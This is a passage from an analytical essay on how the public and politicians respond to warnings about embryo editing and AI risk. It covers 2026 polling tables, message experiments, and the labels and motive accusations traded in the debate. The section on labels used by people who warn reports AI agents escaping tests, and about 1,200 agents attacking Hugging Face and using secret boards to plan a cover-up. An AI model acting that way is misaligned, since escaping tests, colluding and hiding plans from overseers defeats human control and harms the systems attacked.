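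Preventive also accepted the safety condition. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) quotes its co-founder Lucas Harrington, who calls embryo editing potentially one of the century's most important health technologies "if proven to be safe". According to Business Standard (2025), the company has raised about $30 million and promises no human trials until it has established safety. It was also looking at places with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates, which gives critics a reason to watch its actions as well as its promises. The law professor Alta Charo told NPR that she feared this sort of "genome-editing tourism".

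Malcolm Collins, who supports experimental reproductive technologies but is not part of these companies, gave the most dismissive answer. He told NPR (2025) that when people accuse him of playing God, he replies that they would have said the same of any past technology. This reply has some force against a purely moral objection, because people did object to many things they now accept. But the same reply could be given to any warning, including a true one, so it is no evidence about whether a mosaic embryo would become a healthy child.

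Most of the accusations about motives came from the critics. Urnov told NPR that the companies were not being honest and were really in the business of improving babies. Tie denied this on Origin's behalf. The Center for Genetics and Society published an article titled *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. These suspicions have some support. Chase Denecke of Bootstrap Bio said on a podcast that making people "not sick" was not enough. Brian Armstrong, the founder of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, has looked forward to clinics that combine embryo editing with artificial wombs and the testing of thousands of embryos. He named the combination after *Gattaca*, a film about a society that ranks people by their genes. But Denecke's and Armstrong's aims are weak evidence of Tie's, and none of this shows whether Origin's editing is safe.

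In public, the companies mostly treated warnings about safety as warnings. That may be partly because they need lawmakers to lift a ban, which gives them good reason to sound cautious to a reporter. Interviews reveal little about what they say among themselves. They also give up little by agreeing that safety comes first while they cannot legally start a pregnancy.

The agreement also leaves open the hardest question, which is whether an edited child would be healthy. The bioethicist Ana Iltis, commenting on Egli's paper, pointed out that some harmful effects might not appear until after birth. If she is right, experiments on embryos could reveal many dangers but could never rule them all out, so somebody would have to create the first children without knowing whether they would be healthy. Kass made the same objection to cloning in 1998, and it does not depend on disgust.

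## How the public responds to warnings about AI

Warnings about AI have reached far more people than warnings about embryo editing, so there is much more evidence on how the public responds to them. In September 2026, leaders of major AI companies called for slower development, President Trump opposed it, and pollsters asked Americans a wide range of questions. Some questions were about how likely or serious the danger was, and others were about what to do about it. Answers to the two kinds of question can differ a good deal, because someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still oppose a pause.

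### American polls in autumn 2026

Politico had Public First, a London research firm, survey American adults online while the warnings were making headlines. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. Public First also asked about pausing development. *Trump and AI* (2026) is a survey of likely voters from the same week on whether safety or innovation should come first. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports how serious people thought the risks were.

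Later polls covered other questions. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the speed of AI development, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In October, Reuters and Ipsos asked about stricter regulation, while a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, covered particular harms.

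The table gives the percentage of each party's supporters who chose each answer. The partisan gap is the Democratic percentage minus the Republican percentage, in percentage points. Politico grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote instead of by party.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17 | 17 | 0 |
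| | | The risk of this is at least moderate | 61 | 72 | 11 |
| | | Pause AI development | 44 | 58 | 14 |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September, 1,007 likely voters | Put safety before innovation | 73 | 80 | 7 |
| YouGov | 18–21 September, adults | The risks are very serious | 29 | 53 | 24 |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | 24–28 September, adults | AI is developing too fast | 54 | 76 | 22 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | October | Regulate AI more strictly | 61 | 80 | 19 |
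| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October, adults | High risk of human extinction | 24 | 40 | 16 |
| | | High risk of greater economic inequality | 36 | 66 | 30 |

The gap between the two sides ranges from 0 to 30 points, and much of that variation probably comes from differences in the questions. In the Politico poll, the two sides were equally likely to choose the most extreme answer, which The Blaze took as a sign that they share the same fear. But counting everyone who saw at least a moderate risk in the same poll gives a gap of 11 points.

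In the ABC poll, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was almost twice as large for inequality as for extinction. Democrats have worried more than Republicans about inequality for decades, so many people may have given their usual answer about inequality without thinking much about AI. The parties have no such long-standing dispute about hacking, and majorities in both saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems.

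Mentioning the president widens the gap further. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of Republicans and only 4% of Democrats approved of his handling of AI policy, although the same respondents differed by just seven points on safety and innovation. But 42% of Republicans had no opinion on his handling of it. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI, and about three in ten thought neither was. Most people's opinions of AI are probably harder to guess from their party than their opinions of abortion or climate change.

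Support for caution depends on the downsides included in the question. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries such as China. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that people were split when Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. The Fox question presented caution as a way to manage risk, while Politico's presented falling behind as a possible consequence. People were not randomly assigned to the two wordings, so changes in opinion between December and September could also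 explain some of the difference.

### Accepting the danger without wanting a pause

In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause. At least 15% therefore saw the risk without wanting a pause, a combination that listeners tend to overlook. The share is higher if some people wanted a pause for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, and didn't see the risk.

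The same subtraction shows that at least 17% of voters on the right and 14% on the left see this danger but don't want a pause. A listener who assumes that everyone who sees the danger wants a pause would therefore be wrong about at least 15 in every 63 of them, or 24%. The assumption may be more accurate for people who speak publicly about the danger, since campaigners talk about it more than others do.

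The parties differ by 0 points on "almost certainly" and by 14 on a pause, but the fairer comparison is between 11 and 14. If about 700 people in the sample had voted for each side, chance alone could move either gap by around five points, so the poll cannot show that the parties disagree more about the remedy than about the danger.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's success. Republican and Democratic officials had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits. In 2022, however, 43% of the Republicans and 75% of the Democrats thought the government should regulate AI. In 2023 the figures were 68% and 84%, so the gap had halved.

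If solution aversion were strong here, Republican officials who disliked regulation should have played down the risks of AI, but they gave much the same answers as Democrats about most of those risks. But hardly any of the officials faced an actual proposal to restrict AI, and solution aversion may appear only when people do.

People can also oppose a pause while accepting that AI is dangerous. Goddard reports that Trump's voters were especially likely to give high priority to keeping a lead over other countries. Someone who thinks American AI might destroy humanity may think that Chinese AI is more likely to, and that a pause would only change who builds it. This argument depends on how China would respond, and its supporters may be wrong about that.

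Many Americans want something between a halt and the current pace. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% of people wanted companies to slow down their development of powerful AI systems, and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a similar preference for slowing AI over stopping it, although most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. People who want a slowdown have to choose a side when a survey asks a yes-or-no question about a pause. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults earlier, in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did majorities of both parties.

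People can also believe AI is dangerous without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted in May and June. In the poll, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely and did not name AI.

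Not caring is only one possible explanation for this. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the AP, expected self-driving trucks to threaten his job and brought up the film *Terminator*, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." That sounds like the low efficacy in Witte's model of fear appeals, in which people who see no way to protect themselves turn away from a threat. Other voters may have ranked the issues they wanted politicians to deal with this year, or called human extinction "likely" without much thought because their answer to a poll had no consequences for them.

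### Has the partisan gap grown?

Pew Research Center has asked the same question with the same wording since 2021, which makes it possible to track whether the parties are moving apart. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentages who were more concerned, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

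| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | −14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | −14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | −13 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | +7 |

The measured gap between the parties has grown from one point to seven since 2025. Pew questioned 3,488 people for the latest survey on 22–28 June (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). With perhaps 1,700 people from each party, each figure could be off by about three points. The change in the gap depends on four figures, two for each year, so chance alone could produce a change of five or six points. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that the gap has really grown.

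The longer trend is much clearer. Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats by 14 points, but now Democrats are the more worried party. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it has hardly changed among moderates in both parties. Pew also found that the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share went from 70% to 68%.

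This pattern does not fit cultural cognition very well. Under that theory, people with different values should divide over a technology as they learn more about it. Americans have learned more about AI, and the share who said they had heard a lot about it rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026). But people's values on hierarchy and individualism probably changed little in five years, so those values alone cannot explain why the parties switched places.

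An older study did find a role for values. Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed about 3,500 American adults on six uses of AI. Individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and scepticism about technology all helped predict people's attitudes. People's views of AI's benefits predicted whether they wanted it used, but not whether they wanted it governed. These results describe differences between people at one time, so they don't imply that the same party will always be more worried.

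The change of president is a more obvious explanation. Joe Biden was in office during Pew's surveys from 2021 to 2024, and Trump during the last two. Republicans may have grown calmer because a president they trust supports AI, and Democrats more worried because they distrust him. Some of them may have been following their leaders, as in Barber and Pope's experiment. Others may have reasoned that the danger of AI depends on who oversees it, which is not a bias. Many other events could also have contributed, and six surveys are too few to rule them out.

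Pew's question is also about feelings, so it comes closer to measuring affect than judgements of danger. A voter could answer "more concerned" because chatbots help children cheat, yet have no opinion on whether AI could escape human control. The June survey therefore cannot show whether the parties have also moved apart on existential risk or on a pause.

### Why the polls cannot show what Trump's statements did

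In mid-September, equal shares of both sides thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. By late September, the two sides differed by 22 points on whether AI was developing too fast, and in October they differed by 16 points on extinction. Someone who reads these autumn polls in order of date might think that Trump's opposition to a slowdown split the country.

But "almost certainly destroy humanity" and "a high risk of human extinction" are different claims. Politico's answers for near certainty and significant risk, taken together, are probably closer to "high risk". 34% of the right and 43% of the left gave one of those two answers, which is already a gap of nine points. Politico also compared people by how they voted in 2024, which leaves out everyone who didn't vote, while the ABC poll compared people by party, and the pollsters drew their samples from different panels.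 Any of these differences could turn nine points into 16 even if nobody's opinion had changed.

Trump was making his statements while the Politico interviews were under way, so that poll doesn't cleanly measure opinion before the statements either. Probably only some of the participants had heard him reject a slowdown. Pew's June survey came before the statements, but its questions were about something else.

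Quinnipiac did ask the same question before the September dispute and again at the end of that month. In the later poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Trump might still have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents by similar amounts, which would have left the overall figure about the same. In the nanotechnology experiment, the average also stayed almost the same while groups with different values moved in opposite directions.

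Even a perfect before-and-after poll could not isolate Trump's effect on public opinion, because the heads of AI companies were warning about AI in the same weeks and candidates in the November midterm elections were arguing about data centres, regulation and jobs. An experiment could separate these influences. Researchers could tell a random half of a sample that Trump opposes a slowdown, tell the other half nothing, and ask both how large the danger is and whether they support a pause. If the two halves differed only in their answers about a pause, people would be following him on policy without changing their beliefs about the risk.

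### Evidence from other countries

In other countries too, people who see AI as risky may still support some uses of it, including military ones. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey covered six military uses of AI, from advice on non-lethal decisions to weapons that kill without human control. People who saw more risk in AI tended to support these uses more, once the researchers took other attitudes into account. The researchers had predicted the opposite before collecting the data.

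Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. If AI is dangerous, they may want their own country to have it before an enemy does. Another possible explanation is that people who think AI is powerful see it as both riskier and more useful, as in the shared-feeling formula when c is positive. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that people can consider AI risky without opposing it. Support was lowest in every country for weapons that kill without human control, so people were not indifferent to the danger.

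Americans seem unusually worried about AI. Pew found less concern in many of the 24 other countries where it asked about AI. But people outside the United States worry too. On 3–6 November 2026, Naked Science and Russian Field asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Eighteen percent said the fears were definitely justified, 41% said they were probably justified, and 31% said they were exaggerated.

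In Russia, 68% of people over 60 considered the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. The questions differed, and young Americans may have been thinking about jobs. Still, the contrast suggests that older people's fear of new technology does not fully explain worry about AI.

### Experiments with messages about AI

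Some critics argue that warnings about existential risk distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits.

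In experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms, which worried them more to begin with. This is good evidence that one concern does not simply push out the other in a reader's mind. The same may not hold for newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time, so attention to one danger could still crowd out another.

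Kestin and Soares (2026) report larger changes in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded.

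Among the 89 people whom the researchers could match across both surveys, the average estimate rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because those figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%, and a few people changing range can move the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one.

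People who knew less beforehand changed their estimates more. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Bayes' rule would predict this pattern, since an argument is new evidence only to someone who has not heard it. The same pattern would also appear if newcomers were easier to impress, and ten experts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

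The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its estimates were high from the start. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% to a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. The study of the talk had no comparison group. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, so listeners who disliked the talk may have left before the second. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. The study shows that a warning can move an interested audience in the intended direction, but it does not show how a hostile audience would respond.

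The answers also show that people can treat a risk as a priority without thinking a disaster is likely. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although 43% put the probability below 40%. At least 36% must therefore have held both views, which are consistent when the possible loss is so large.

Neither study tested whether the speaker's identity matters. Hoes and Gilardi varied the content of the headlines, and everyone in the Harvard study heard the same two people. Research on criticism from outsiders suggests that a warning from an AI engineer might offend other engineers less than the same warning from a campaigner. To test this, researchers would need to vary only the speaker's name and background, then ask listeners how dangerous they think AI is and what they think the speaker wants.

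## Labels and accusations of motive in the AI risk debate

In public arguments about AI, people often answer a claim and describe the person who made it in the same reply. For example, "China won't slow down, and these people are a cult" combines a claim about China with a claim about the people being answered, and either could be true without the other. People have argued this way about advanced technology for more than 25 years.

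### Early labels

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in the magazine *Wired* that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves beyond anyone's control. He proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous research. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied with "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists". The label in the title adds nothing to their substantive argument, which is that Joy had left society out of his forecast. They pointed out that public protest had already held back genetically modified food in Europe, and argued that people would also shape robots and nanotechnology as those technologies developed.

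The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, used to give a mock prize called the Luddite Award. It gave the 2015 award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, meaning people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines, whereas Musk had just helped to found OpenAI. The foundation argued that frightening talk could reduce public support for AI research, but true warnings could have the same effect.

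In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that the award's definition of a Luddite would cover some of the people who contributed most to computing. He thought the debate was turning tribal, as the debates over nuclear power and genetically modified organisms had. In his account, one tribe hides the risks and accuses critics of Luddism, while the other insists that nobody can solve the problems. Supporters who speak honestly about a technology's faults then look like traitors, although they are often best able to fix those faults.

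In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World". TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions, summarises his argument that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed and that fears of extinction are overblown. Andreessen also divided the people who wanted AI regulated into "Baptists", who sincerely believed in the danger, and "bootleggers", who stood to profit from the rules. The names come from the campaign to ban alcohol in the United States. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", later that year, he wrote that people would die if AI were slowed and called such deaths a form of murder. If AI would cure diseases, a delay would lead to deaths, and anyone who proposes a pause should count them. But calling them murder also accuses people who may be trying to prevent more deaths than the delay would cause.

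### Two warnings from inside the industry

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he warned in posts that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives".

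Coxon was more measured in interviews. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared what the company would do under greater pressure. These statements weaken the accusation but not the warning, which was a forecast about future systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

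Four days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Amodei accuses the industry of having "lied to people" about the technology's risks.

### Trump's "hoax" and other replies

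President Trump responded on Monday 14 September with six posts on his social network Truth Social. RedState's *Trump* (2026), from a site that largely supports him, reprints three of them. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, explained the posts to reporters the next day, and the left-wing site Truthout quotes him in *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's White House AI adviser and still co-chaired his science council, spoke to CBS News. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, gave an interview that appears in Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026).

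The table separates what each man said about AI from what he said about the people giving the warnings.

| Speaker | About AI and the proposed slowdown | About the people who warn |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | China will not hold back. AI will bring more growth than oil or the internet. Slow permits are sending investment abroad. | They are spreading a hoax for an "Evil Cause" and work for people who do not want the best for the United States. |
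| Johnson | People will not all be dead in ten years. Earlier alarms were false. | The media and social media get "spun up". |
| Sacks | China would race ahead during a pause. Companies can manage the risks and are responsible for doing so. | Politicians have an incentive to amplify fear before an election. |
| Sankar | The predictions have no technical basis. AI can create jobs. | They belong to a "doomsday cult". |

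Anyone who wants a pause should answer the argument about China. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, which is hostile to Trump, also reports that Beijing had dismissed the calls for safeguards. But the argument is about the remedy and gives no reason to think the danger is smaller.

Calling a warning a hoax accuses the person who gave it of deliberate deception. The evidence about Coxon and Hubinger doesn't fit that accusation well. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and Hubinger gave his estimate while still working for the company. Sincere people can still be wrong, though, so this evidence doesn't make extinction any more likely.

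Johnson's interpretation of the word leaves out the accusation of deceit. He said Trump meant that people would not all be dead in ten years. With this prediction, Johnson was responding to a stronger claim than the warning made, since Coxon had only said "could". If Hubinger put the risk at 15%, for example, he would think there was an 85% chance that AI does not kill everyone within the decade. He and Johnson could both expect to be alive in 2036 and still disagree about whether the risk is worth running.

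Trump also compared the warnings to the investigation of his links with Russia, his two impeachments and climate change. Past false alarms would be a fair reason to doubt the warnings if the same people had raised both. But Trump did not show that they had, and he counted climate change as a false alarm despite the scientific evidence for it, as the AFP report in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) notes. The Russia investigation and the impeachments have no bearing on whether engineers can switch off a computer system. Trump's opponents supported both, so his supporters mainly learn from the comparison which side the warnings belong to.

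Sankar's charge that the predictions have no technical basis would be a strong objection if he supported it, but he argued only that people had predicted disaster since the early 2000s, before today's systems existed. That is a reason to ask what the early predictions were based on, but it does not address what recent systems have done. The Townhall article adds that existing laws against fraud and hacking cover the real harms. That may be true of crimes people commit with AI, but it has little bearing on a system that nobody controls.

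### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks had been questioning the motives behind the warnings for more than a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article on a partisan site, quotes a May 2025 podcast in which he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm. He then asked why people were exaggerating and suggested that they had an agenda. In asking this, he assumed he had already won the argument about evidence, because only a false or inflated claim needs a hidden motive to explain it.

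*Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Sacks gave reasons for thinking that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Some people had expected a single AI model to improve itself so fast that it left every competitor behind. Sacks replied that the leading models performed about equally well and that companies kept overtaking one another. This is a suitable way to answer a forecast, because it compares the prediction with what happened. His reply is evidence against one route to disaster, at least up to that date, but not against the possibility that several competing companies each build something they cannot control.

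The phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" dates from November 2025, ten months before Coxon resigned. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports Sacks's claim that wealthy supporters of effective altruism had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its members prioritize preventing catastrophes. As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for the gap to show what effect the donors' money had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than the dangers the donors talk about. If he is right, the donors' message is probably not the main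 source of the distrust.

*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X defending Sacks, says that the *Wall Street Journal* published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon's posts and that three people from advocacy groups shared the posts within 15 minutes. The timing suggests that Coxon spoke to the newspaper in advance and that an existing network helped to spread his message. People who want attention for a resignation often plan it, even when what they have to say is true.

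Sacks's accusations are also hard to reconcile with Trump's. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. If regulation would do that, Amodei had no obvious selfish reason to ask for it. Sacks has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to protect established companies from new competitors. On that theory, regulation would help Anthropic. Sacks's practical objection is stronger. He compared testing every model before release to queuing at the Department of Motor Vehicles and predicted years of delay, which people can check against how long other regulators take.

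Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that Sacks also told Amodei to explain how AI could be made safe or "step aside", arguing that it made no sense for someone who feared AI to build it. Coxon had written in his posts that Anthropic's staff believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon thought this was a bad reason, and it may be, but it closely resembles Sacks's own argument that America should not pause because China would carry on.

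Sacks has also given warnings. He has said that a company that trains an AI system to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, is following a "recipe for Frankenstein". After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, he predicted a censorship state "turbocharged by superintelligence", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). A Democrat could call this fearmongering by an investor who dislikes regulation, but that would not answer his warnings, just as calling Coxon a "doomer" does not answer Coxon's.

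### Republicans who disagreed

In a post on 19 September, Trump blamed the "hoax" on the Democrats and said it had begun with attacks on data centres. In *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, Stan (2026) checks this claim against a poll in which 47% of Republicans opposed building data centres for AI. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said the data centre companies "dug their own grave". However, people may oppose data centres because of the noise or the electricity bills rather than a fear of extinction.

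Some Republicans in Congress were working on laws that make sense only if AI models can be dangerous. Freedom Bunker's article on the Democrats, citing Reuters, reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had been negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar before the election. Their bill would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe. In the House, Nathaniel Moran of Texas and the Democrat Ted Lieu had proposed letting the Homeland Security secretary order companies to shut down AI products. These lawmakers disagreed with Trump about the remedy. They could support such a law without believing that AI might cause human extinction, or saying in public that the president is wrong to call that risk a hoax.

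The White House was also divided. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had met almost daily with other officials worried about the lack of safeguards. Outside the White House, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon shared a platform with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to demand restrictions, although only Sanders wanted an immediate pause.

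Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reports that employees of AI companies still fear the issue will become partisan, with people treating warnings of catastrophe as opposition to Trump. A Defense Department post that month called for "Americanism, not effective altruism", which makes agreement with the warnings sound disloyal. If people accept that label, Republicans like Moran will find it harder to say they are worried.

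### The charge from the left

Many left-wing critics think the warnings serve the companies that give them. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that a technology powerful enough to end humanity also sounds worth an enormous investment, and that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, blames the press for overlooking a deadlier problem: American regulators no longer function. When he introduces Coxon, Bode puts "AI researcher" in quotation marks and points out how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic, but does not mention that Coxon had spent three years on this research at two companies.

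A chief executive seeking investors could plausibly use such warnings as a sales pitch. This explains Coxon's warnings less well, since he had given up his shares and was urging researchers to consider a pause. The explanation also works only if investors treat "this could kill everyone" as a reason to buy, but Outlook India reported that the same week's alarm contributed to a fall in the stock market. Seymour's claim about distraction does not depend on anyone's motives, though Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on people who read headlines about catastrophe.

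Much like Sacks, Stoller (2026) complains in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that companies use frightening predictions to decide how the government will regulate them. Both distrust Anthropic for similar reasons, but Sacks wants less regulation of AI, while Stoller objects to letting the industry write it. An accusation of regulatory capture therefore does not show what the rules should be.

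Truthout quotes Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, as saying that nobody can trust "these self-interested billionaires", but that people should take seriously their warning that the technology is dangerous. She wants strict regulation written with the help of independent experts.

### Labels used by people who warn

Some people who warn about AI describe their opponents just as harshly. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, reviews a summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of tests at several companies. In the largest case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the software platform Hugging Face and used secret message boards to plan a cover-up. These incidents are good evidence that companies can temporarily lose control of their systems, but much weaker evidence that a future system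 will kill everyone. Coxon himself said that current models could not do this.

People usually apply the word "denier" to someone who rejects an established fact, such as the warming of the climate. Using it in the AI debate obscures the difference between the attack on Hugging Face, which is an established fact, and a 10% chance of extinction, which is one person's estimate. Someone who accepts every detail of the attack but puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand disputes that estimate without denying any established fact.

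Other writers attribute strategies to their opponents. Zvi, in *AI #189*, says that the main response to the growing concern is to attack anyone associated with AI safety, to turn one party against it. The attacks are real, but many of the attackers may believe what they say. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, says that the writer Robert Wright called his article about lobbyists who link AI safety advocates to China "AI and the New McCarthyism". The comparison fits if the lobbyists accuse people of disloyalty without evidence. But like "hoax", it also encourages readers to judge the dispute by an older one in which they already dislike one side.

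### The money on both sides

Each side accuses the other of taking money from interested people, and each is partly right.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of the movement, estimates that a few donors have spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI, Roytburg reports. The largest was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funder is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The organisation replied that it supports nonpartisan work and also wants society to realise AI's benefits. The *Follow the Power* newsletter lists more than $4.1 million in 2025 grant recommendations from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to Encode AI, the AI Policy Institute and the AI Futures Project.

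Some of the same people have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led a $124 million investment in the company in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder and Dario's sister. If Tallinn still holds his stake, a slowdown of the whole industry could reduce its value, while rules that mainly kept out new competitors could increase it. It is therefore unclear whether he would gain financially from exaggerating the danger.

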